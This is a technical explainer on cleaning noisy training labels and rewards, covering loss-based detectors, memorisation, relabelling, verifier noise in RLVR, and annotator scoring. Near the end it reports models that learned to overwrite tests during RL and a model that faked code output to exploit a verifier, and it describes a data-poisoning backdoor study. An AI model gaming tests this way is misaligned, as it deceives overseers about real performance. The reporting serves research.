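All of these detectors compare a recorded label with what a model has learned from similar examples. If there are few similar examples, a correct label can also conflict with the model's prediction. For example, if a message is abusive only in a dialect the model has rarely seen, the model might give the correct label, "harmful", a 10% chance, for a loss of 2.3. An ordinary friendly message mislabelled "harmful" could have the same loss. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training.

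The refinements help only partly. The thresholds in confident learning adjust for a difficult class, but not for a small group within a class. Averaging the margin over many passes gives the network time to learn a difficult example. Even so, when Pleiss and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures had a negative average margin. (The cut-off can lie below zero, so the method would not delete all of these.)

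Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang used a simple word-based classifier to search Amazon reviews for wrong star ratings. Most of the flags they list look reasonable, except on sarcastic reviews, such as a one-star review that reads "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." They also checked 500 of their ImageNet flags by hand. In 58% of cases, the label was wrong, the picture showed several objects, or the class definitions overlapped. The other 42% had none of these problems. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 do not closely match the ones people recognise.

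Suppose a dataset of 1,000 messages contains 50 with wrong labels, 100 that are correctly labelled but of a rare kind, and 850 that are ordinary and correctly labelled. A detector for mislabelled examples flags 80% of the errors, 30% of the rare messages and 2% of the ordinary ones.

| | Before | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct label, rare kind | 100 | 30 | 70 |
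| Correct label, ordinary | 850 | 17 | 833 |
| Total | 1,000 | 87 | 913 |

Deleting 87 examples reduces the share of wrong labels from 5% to 1.1%, but only 40 of them were mislabelled. The deletions also shrink the rare group from 10% of the data to 7.7%. A correctly labelled message from the rare group was 15 times as likely to be deleted as an ordinary one. The same problem arises with preference pairs that are difficult for a reward model.

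The proportion of deleted examples that are mislabelled depends heavily on how many labels were wrong to begin with. With the same three flagging rates and the same mix of correct messages, mislabelled examples make up 80% of deletions when 20% of the labels are wrong, but only 14% when 1% are wrong. A detector that does well on a heavily corrupted dataset may therefore delete mostly good examples from a carefully labelled one.

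Mistakes that cluster cause a different problem. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, show that with ten classes and random flips, an ideal classifier can still recover the right answers until 90% of the labels are wrong, because until then the right label remains the most common one for each kind of item. If each class flips to only one other class, the limit is 50%. When the flips depended on the item itself, their networks could lose a good deal of accuracy with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Methods designed to cope with noisy labels lost accuracy as well. (Wrong answers in reinforcement learning, where they determine which outputs earn a reward, are a separate matter.)

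When labelling mistakes are clustered, a detector can flag the correct labels instead of the wrong ones. If annotators mark 60% of the harmless messages in some dialect as harmful, a model trained on those labels will learn to classify such messages as harmful, and the 40% that were labelled correctly will look mislabelled. Wei and colleagues found that the mistakes people make on CIFAR-10 depend on the picture, so good results with randomly flipped labels are weak evidence that a detector will work on human errors.

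### What a single example can be worth

A team might accept losing 30 rare messages out of 1,000 if the model learned little from them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a mathematical argument that it can lose a lot. Feldman measures how far a learning algorithm A memorises the label of example i in a dataset S as

mem(A, S, i) = P[h(x_i) = y_i | trained on S] − P[h(x_i) = y_i | trained on S without i]

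where h is the resulting model. If models get an example right 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.75.

The argument treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as species of bird photographed from different angles. A few are common and many are rare, which is what "long-tailed" means. In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/n, so they will appear about as often in new data, and memorising the single example improves accuracy on the new ones. Others are much rarer and appeared by luck, so memorising them gains almost nothing. An algorithm can't tell the two cases apart from one example, so it has to memorise both to get the benefit of the first.

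Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the expected error:

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[number of single examples that A gets wrong]

Here opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve, and a single example is one that appears only once in the data. The cost of each is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation. This is the frequency one should expect, on average, of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n draws.

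Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, with the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Failing on all of them would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten equally common classes, guessing would get a tenth of them right, which reduces the increase to about 7 points. That is large compared with the best possible error in this setting, which is about 15%.

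The argument also covers mislabelled examples. If an example is the only one of its kind, memorising its label helps as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, though the benefit shrinks as the label becomes less certain. If the data contain many similar examples with a different label, memorising the odd one out is unnecessary and can do harm. This suggests that the decision to delete an example should depend on whether many similar examples have a different label, not on high loss alone. A "dog" label on one of 500 similar pictures of sparrows is a good candidate for removal, but an odd-looking label on a picture unlike any other is not.

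Feldman's result assumes that a model cannot infer the label of a rare example from the rest of the data. This may not hold for a language model already trained on other text in the dialect, and removing a labelled example would then do less harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, also says it is unclear how closely typical datasets match the settings in which researchers have proved that memorisation is necessary.

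Experiments support the main idea. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), trained thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image collections. Each picture was in some subsets and not others, so they could estimate its memorisation score. Removing the most memorised pictures from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. They also found many cases where one memorised picture improved accuracy on a very similar test picture. The memorised pictures include mislabelled ones, so accuracy fell despite any benefit from removing errors. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) ran a similar test on language tasks and also found that removing the most memorised examples did more harm than random removal.

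Rare examples may also be useful beyond their own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine what it has memorised from rare examples to handle new combinations of features. If so, counting how many future messages resemble a deleted message will underestimate its value.

### Up-weighting the same examples

Some researchers do the opposite of filtering to improve accuracy on the groups where a model performs worst. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues train a first model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and count those examples many times over when training a second model. If most waterbirds in a dataset appear against water, for instance, the first model tends to fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Giving those pictures more weight improves accuracy on that group,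 whereas a small-loss filter would remove many of them.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, report how large the effect can be for a related method. They worked with MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second. Models often learn shortcuts on this task, such as answering "yes" when the two sentences share many words. Sanh and colleagues first trained a very small model, which picked up such shortcuts. They then froze it and added its scores to those of a larger model during training:

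e_j = w_j + m_j

Here w_j is the small model's score for answer j, m_j is the larger model's, and the loss depends on their sum. The larger model learns little from examples the small model gets confidently right, because the loss is already low, and a lot from examples the small model gets confidently wrong, because it has to outweigh the small model's scores. After training, the larger model makes predictions without the small one.

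The researchers tested the resulting model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to defeat the word-overlap shortcut. On pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4%. On pairs where it gives the right answer, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, and on ordinary MNLI items it fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Mixing in some of the normal loss brought MNLI accuracy back up to 83.3% but reduced accuracy on the first kind of pair to 41.4%. So the method made the model more robust to shifted data but somewhat less accurate on familiar data.

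Up-weighting also magnifies label errors. In the example of 1,000 messages, suppose the team counts the 87 flagged messages five times each instead of deleting them. The rare group grows from 10% to 16.3% of the total weight, and wrong labels grow from 5% to 15.6%. Whether to delete or up-weight therefore depends on what the high-loss examples are, which the team cannot tell from the loss alone. Liu and colleagues partly get around this by tuning their method on a validation set with known groups, where they can check whether the worst-served group benefits.

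### Ambiguous and hard-to-learn examples

Changes in a model's predictions during training can help distinguish between high-loss examples. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) computes two numbers for each example. Confidence is the average probability that the model gives to the recorded label over all passes through the data, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. The paper calls examples with high variability ambiguous, those with high confidence and low variability easy to learn, and those with low confidence and low variability hard to learn. Many of the hard-to-learn examples turn out to have wrong labels.

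The researchers then trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on a third of the data at a time. The table shows results for WinoGrande, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense. The outside test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a similar set of problems that other people wrote independently.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the outside test |
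|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third gave a score 1.6 points higher than the full dataset on the outside test, but 1.0 point lower on WinoGrande itself. The highest-confidence third, which is roughly what a very aggressive small-loss filter would keep, did worse than a random third on both. Even the hard-to-learn examples were more useful than the easy ones, despite their label errors. Training on ambiguous examples also worked well for two datasets of sentence pairs. With SNLI, for example, it raised accuracy on an outside test from 61.8% to 63.5%.

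A team may still need some easy examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the WinoGrande data to less than a quarter, keeping only the most ambiguous examples, training failed altogether. Replacing a few of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed that, but lowered accuracy on the outside test.

In a later study, *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) repeated the exercise on SNLI with a smaller model. Training on the full dataset did best, with 89.8% accuracy on SNLI's test set, against 88.9% for the most ambiguous third, 87.9% for a random third and 82.9% for the easiest third. They call this "out-of-distribution" accuracy, but the test set comes from the same source as the training data. The full dataset also did best on that kind of test in the WinoGrande experiment, so the two studies conflict less than they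 appear to.

The two studies differ on the hard-to-learn examples. In the later study, a model trained on the hardest third reached only 58.6%. In the earlier one, RoBERTa-large trained on its own hardest third reached 91.8% on the SNLI test set. Mixing hard and ambiguous examples in equal parts gave 40.2%, which is close to guessing among three answers and far below either kind alone. Some of this may be bad luck in training, because only one model was trained per subset. But the hard examples also included mislabelled pairs, and a smaller model may need more easy examples to learn the task at all.

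### Hard examples and deliberate attacks

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that removing hard examples improved one kind of robustness. They used adversarial training, in which a model learns from pictures altered slightly to fool it. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often models got them wrong during training, then removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest.

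| Pictures removed | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest pictures made the network more resistant to attack but less accurate on normal pictures. Lee and colleagues explain this with a model in which hard examples lack the features that survive an attack, so the network can fit them only by memorising details or relying on features that an attacker can easily change.

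The study also provides good evidence that most hard examples are not mislabelled. With normal training, a model trained on only the 10,000 hardest pictures reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for one trained on only the 10,000 easiest. That would be very unlikely if most of the hard labels were wrong. With adversarial training, the model trained on only the hardest pictures reached 19.9% on normal pictures and 8.7% under attack, which is worse than guessing. The same pictures can therefore help or harm a model depending on the training method.

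Removing up to about 20% of the pictures improved resistance to attack, but removing more reduced it, and the best amount varied with the strength of the attack. Lee and colleagues then tried keeping the hard pictures but softening their labels, so that the training target puts a little probability on the other classes. This gave a similar gain in resistance with a smaller loss of accuracy on normal pictures. Their final method softens each label in proportion to how difficult the picture is.

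### Checking flagged examples instead of deleting them

A team can also use a detector only to choose which labels people check. In the example of 1,000 messages, careful annotators would review the 87 flagged ones, correct 40 labels and leave the other 47 unchanged. The error rate would fall to 1.0%, slightly lower than after deletion, and the team would keep all 100 messages of the rare kind.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues simulated relabelling in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), using 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 30% of which had wrong labels. They gave each picture a score, Φ = CE − H. CE is the cross-entropy between the existing labels and the model's prediction, which is high when the two disagree. H is the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model is unsure. A picture therefore scores highest when the model confidently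 places it in a different class. Starting with the highest-scoring picture, the simulation drew new labels from the answers that around 50 real annotators had given until one answer had a majority, then moved on to the next picture.

After this process had relabelled about a third of the pictures, test accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.4%. It rose to 70.9% when the ranking came from a better model that had first learned from the pictures without labels. Training on entirely correct labels gave 73.6%. Making 90% of the labels correct took about 2.5 times as many new annotations in a random order as with an ordinary model's ranking on CIFAR-10, and 3 times as many on a collection of chest X-rays.

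The gains depend on annotators who can judge the flagged examples. If no annotator speaks the dialect, the panel may "correct" labels that were right, leaving the rare messages in the data with wrong labels. The score also ranks ambiguous items last because they take more annotations to settle. That makes sense on a tight budget, but the most contested items will often keep their original labels.

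## Wrong answers in tasks that can be checked

The case for cleaning is strongest when someone can establish the right answer to each question without asking the annotators. A sum has one correct result even if people disagree about it, so replacing a wrong answer doesn't erase a minority view. The same is true of much of mathematics and programming, and developers train language models on both with a method that requires correct answers.

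### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model practises on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each question, and the program, called a verifier, gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics the verifier usually compares the final result with an answer key. In programming it runs the code on a set of tests. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then gives each response an "advantage":

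A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for response i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all responses to the same question. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

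A wrong label always adds to the loss in ordinary classification, but here its effect depends on whether the model produces the wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the answer key lists 15. If none of the model's eight responses gives 15, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If two of them give 15, training makes that mistake more likely. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "inactive" if the model never produces it and "active" if it sometimes does.

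### Reports that wrong rewards do little harm

In 2025 two groups reported that RLVR works surprisingly well with bad rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. They flipped every reward on a random share of the questions, so that right responses got 0 and wrong ones got 1. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. With 50% flipped, training failed. They also rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model's reasoning became so long that it ran out of space before answering.

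In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training. The model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They also trained it on answers that were all meant to be wrong, and it came within about 5 points of the model trained on correct answers.

Both groups think the training mostly brought out abilities the models already had. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards carry no information, because of clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a response. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it does not run, and under spurious rewards the share of such responses rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often did not improve Llama3 or OLMo2, two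 other model families.

The explanation is still in dispute. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen had already trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But contamination is unlikely to explain everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random word fragments with coin-toss rewards. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem.

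On either account, a large gain from bad rewards is poor evidence that the quality of the answers is unimportant.

### When the wrong answers really are wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the answers that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated them, and they had been marked as not matching the key, but 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers and the key listed only one. In other cases, the program that compared answers had missed a match because the answer was written in a different form.

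They then removed right answers from the data that was meant to contain only wrong ones. The language model GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program compared the supposedly wrong answer with the list, and a second model looked for matches the program had missed. The researchers checked 100 cases by hand, improved the instructions and repeated the process. They found no errors in the last 100 cases, which puts the error rate below about 3%. The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Some right answers may have remained, because if only 16.4% of the original answers had been right, the sample of 20 would have had about a 1-in-100 chance of containing 8 or more. If so, the experiment understates the harm from wrong answers.

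Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this set and on a clean one. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 8.5 lower on those from AMC, an easier one. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training with random whole numbers as the answers lowered the model's scores by 6.7 to 27.8 points from where they started.

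The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The first tenth added about 50% more to the loss than an average tenth, so cleaning is worthwhile even for a dataset that is mostly right.

The wrong answers were the model's own, so it could easily produce them again. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with clean data, and its responses became less varied. When given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. A team watching only the training reward would have thought the wrong answers worked better than clean data.

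Zhu and Kang also tested five improved versions of GRPO on data in which half of the answers were wrong. One of them, PGFC, corrects the training signal for a known error rate, and they gave it the true rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same noisy data.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found models more tolerant of wrong labels. It also used a model's most common wrong answers as labels, but in most settings, training with up to 30% wrong labels gave results close to those from clean labels. At 50% and above, performance fell for Llama on mathematics and for Qwen on puzzles about graphs, which are uncommon in the text that models learn from. Llama's training reward hardly changed as more labels became wrong, which suggests that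 the model was memorising them. The experiments used only problems that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts, so training always had a right response to reinforce.

### Correcting answers compared with deleting questions

Errors made by people can do as much damage as artificial ones. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and together they corrected 372 examples (62%). Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples, and tested them on BIRD questions that other people had already corrected. Models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples. With PGFC, models trained on the originals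 were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

This is strong evidence for correcting labels, but the experiment did not test deleting the 372 faulty examples and training on the remaining 228. Deletion would probably also have removed many of the ambiguous or complicated questions, which users will keep asking.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much accuracy would be lost by deleting problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems after replacing some of the answers with strings that the model would almost never write. Every response to such a problem scores 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem, much as if it had been deleted. (Real deletion would also free computing time for the remaining problems.) Average accuracy on six maths tests was 44.5% with a tenth of the answers replaced and 36.1% with half replaced.

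The training process can also correct the labels. After an initial period, it replaces a problem's recorded answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has been getting more common and has also been the most common one over the training so far. With half of the original answers wrong, this raised accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%, slightly above the result with only a tenth wrong. The problems were still useful once they had better answers. But the method relies on the model getting most problems right before it learns the wrong labels. If the model keeps making the same mistake on some kind of problem, the rule can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

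### How bad a verifier can be

Verifiers make mistakes too. A set of tests may pass a faulty program (a false positive) or fail a sound one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that if such errors are random, one number determines whether training helps:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses that get a reward, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong ones that do. Suppose a set of tests passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. J is then 0.7, and a correct program earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of a correct response over a wrong one is J/σ. If p is the probability of a wrong response, then in the simplest version of their model it changes at the rate

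dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive. Wrong responses therefore become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems and altered the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training.

| Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | J | Accuracy after training |
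|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

In the two rows where J is 0.3, rewarding wrong programs seems to do more harm than failing to reward correct ones. The paper claims that noise changes how fast a model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches, so with J at 0.5, training should take about twice as long and reach the same accuracy. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to confirm this. Many teams also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. According to the theory, a lower J then leads to a lower final accuracy, however long training continues.

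J explains most of what Lv and colleagues found. Flipping 40% of rewards gives J = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is enough to learn from, and flipping 50% gives J = 0. But J does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4.

### Errors that repeat

Zhu and Kang object that real errors are not random in this way, because they depend on the question. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 200 of 1,000 questions. The model gets every question right half of the time, and on those 200 questions, 40% of its wrong responses match the key. Over all the questions, the verifier rewards 80% of right responses and 8% of wrong ones, so J is 0.72. On the 200 questions alone, it rewards no right responses and 40% of wrong ones, so J is −0.4. Training therefore teaches the model wrong answers to those questions, even though J is positive overall.

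Experiments with random noise also tend to redraw the noise each time a question comes up. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and, with some probability, flipped all of a question's test results each time it appeared. Results stayed within 1 point of clean training with up to 20% noise, though the margin of error would allow a loss of nearly 3 points, and they dropped substantially once noise reached 40%. At 20% noise, a question that comes up ten times gets the right rewards about eight times, which outweighs the other two, whereas a question with a wrong answer in the key gets the wrong rewards all ten times. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not cover such persistent errors. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic studies disagree mostly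 because they tested different kinds of noise.

A verifier's mistakes can also become more frequent as the model learns to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier that also rewarded any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of its responses and mostly kept doing the sums properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code it could not run and make up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The false-positive rate can be very low when such a collapse begins, so measuring J before training would not have revealed the danger.

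Correcting the answer key doesn't fix this problem, because the fault is in the verifier. Some verifier faults are fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines mistakes in tests that programmers already use. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The mistakes didn't spread over 800 steps of training, probably because the model found no general way to exploit them.

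### Wrong labels and deliberate attacks

Wrong labels can make a classifier easier to attack even when its ordinary accuracy looks fine. A large network can memorise a mislabelled picture and will then usually give the wrong answer for nearly identical pictures too. Few ordinary pictures are close enough to a mislabelled one to be affected, but an attacker who can make small changes to a picture can bring it close enough.

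Suppose 1% of 50,000 training pictures have wrong labels, and the model learns a small pocket of wrong answers around each of those 500 pictures. Suppose also that an attacker can reach any given pocket from one test picture in 1,000. If the pockets are scattered independently, the attacker can reach at least one of them from a share of 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, of test pictures. Cutting the wrong labels to 50 reduces that share to about 5%, though test accuracy might hardly change.

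Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues made this argument in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (2020) and supported it with experiments. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks do not learn some of the mislabelled training pictures. This is another reason to correct labels, though it may not show up in ordinary test accuracy. Lee and colleagues' finding that removing hard pictures improves resistance to attack is different, because most of those pictures had correct labels.

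### Small amounts of bad data

A small share of bad data can matter if it teaches the model a habit that later training rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on six models that first learned from another model's worked solutions. In 1.2% of those solutions, the other model had cheated the tests instead of solving the problem. The researchers then trained the six models with RLVR in a setting where the models could overwrite the tests. Two of them, both from the Qwen family, began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Two of eight models that had not seen such solutions also learned to cheat, but their performance levelled off instead of collapsing.

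Deletion was the right remedy in this case. Keeping only the solutions that really solved the problem removed the inherited cheating, whereas keeping every solution that passed the tests would have preserved it, because the cheating was meant to pass the tests.

Planted data can be even rarer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents that taught language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A filter based on high loss may miss such documents because a short, regular pattern is easy to learn.

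Bad rewards can also damage abilities outside the task. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on maths with noisy rewards. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, a drop that a maths test alone would not have shown.

### What makes cleaning pay

Cleaning helps most when people can work out the right answer independently, when the same error appears every time the question does, and when the model is likely to produce the wrong answer itself. The mathematics and database experiments met all three conditions. Researchers also supplied better answers in these experiments, so the model could still learn from every question. The evidence for cleaning in RLVR is therefore mostly evidence for correcting answers. Most of it also comes from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and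 Joshi review used Qwen.

Even in mathematics, strict filters discard correct answers. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 responses that a verifier had rejected were correct. The verifier had most often rejected these because their language, formatting or notation differed from the answer key. A team that kept only the accepted responses would have less of the unusual notation and fewer of the other languages that its users write in.

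A weak verifier may be more useful for weighting answers than for deleting them. Some teams have no answer key, so they use majority voting, which means training the model on the answer it gives most often. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to improve this method with a verifier whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Using the same verifier to delete the answers it didn't approve made the results worse.

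## Telling careless annotators from dissenting ones

Most judgements about harm, tone or quality can't be checked against known correct answers, so teams often check the annotators instead. Crowdsourcing sites pay by the task, which gives annotators a reason to click through without reading, and teams want to remove the work of those who do. Often they have only the labels to go on, and careless annotators and careful ones with unusual views both disagree with the majority.

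Suppose ten annotators label the same 100 messages. Eight of them agree on every message, calling 20 harmful and 80 harmless. The ninth, Ana, reads carefully and agrees about the 20, but also labels 25 of the others harmful. The tenth, Ben, labels every message harmless without reading it. Ana matches the eight on 75 messages and Ben matches them on 80, so a team that ranked people by raw agreement would remove Ana first.

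### Four ways to score annotators

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. A team can score an annotator by averaging their kappa with each of the other annotators. Ana's average is 0.42, while Ben's kappa is 0 with everybody because he always gives the same label, which matches other annotators' labels exactly as often as expected by chance.

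Kappa gets this case right, but only because the other eight agree perfectly. On subjective tasks, genuine annotators agree much less. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for the emotion dataset GoEmotions and 0.46 for the hate speech dataset HateXplain. A score of 0 stands out less there, and a lasting difference of opinion also lowers an annotator's score. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) notes that removing the annotator with the lowest agreement always raises the overall figure, however good that person's work was. A team trying only to raise that figure could therefore keep removing annotators until one was left.

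*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a method that gives each annotator a table of error rates instead of a single score. Dawid and Skene developed it for patient records whose true values nobody knew. In annotator w's table, the entry e_w[k, c] is the probability that w answers k when the right label is c. The calculation alternates between two steps until the estimates settle, according to documentation from Toloka, a crowdsourcing company.

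1. Estimate how likely each label is for each item, given the answers and the current error rates: P(c | answers) ∝ p(c) · Π_w e_w[y_w, c], where p(c) is how common label c is and y_w is w's answer.
2. Update everyone's error rates, using those probabilities in place of the unknown truth.

With the ten annotators above, the estimates settle on the answers of the other eight. Judged against those answers, Ben misses every harmful message, and his answers carry no weight because he gives every message the same label. Ana never misses a harmful message but wrongly flags 31% of the harmless ones. The method assumes that each item has one right label, so it treats Ana's 25 considered judgements as errors.

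MACE, the model that Hovy and colleagues introduced, describes an annotator by a competence θ, which is the chance that the person is trying on any given item, and by ξ, the mix of answers they give when they are not:

P(answer a) = θ · 1[a = T] + (1 − θ) · ξ(a)

Here T is the right label, and 1[a = T] is 1 if the answer matches it and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that anyone who tries gives the right label, which Hovy and colleagues admit does not match reality. The best fit is θ = 0 for Ben and θ = 0.69 for Ana, as if she had clicked "harmful" on 31% of the messages without reading them.

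On three language tasks with expert answers, MACE's competence scores correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each annotator got right. Average kappa correlated at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13, with the last figure coming from a task on which nearly everyone agreed, where kappa works badly. MACE therefore measures annotators' accuracy well when right answers exist. Hovy and colleagues meant it to give weak annotators less weight rather than discard them, although other researchers have since used it for removal. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses both MACE and Dawid–Skene as standard comparisons.

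CrowdTruth comes from researchers who regard disagreement as information. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) aims to avoid marking down annotators for unclear items, or items for bad annotators. It scores each annotator by multiplying two numbers, the average similarity of their answers to each other annotator's and the similarity of their answers to everyone else's combined. Items on which annotators agree count for more, and the calculation repeats as the scores for items and annotators change.

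This penalizes lone dissenters heavily. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of an item on which 19 of 20 annotators choose one label. Because 90% of pairs agree, the item looks clear and the remaining annotator's disagreement gets a high weight. If the 20 split evenly between two labels, only 47% of pairs agree, so the item carries about half the weight. The method protects people who differ on items that divide everyone, but it still heavily penalizes someone who sees a problem that nearly everyone else misses.

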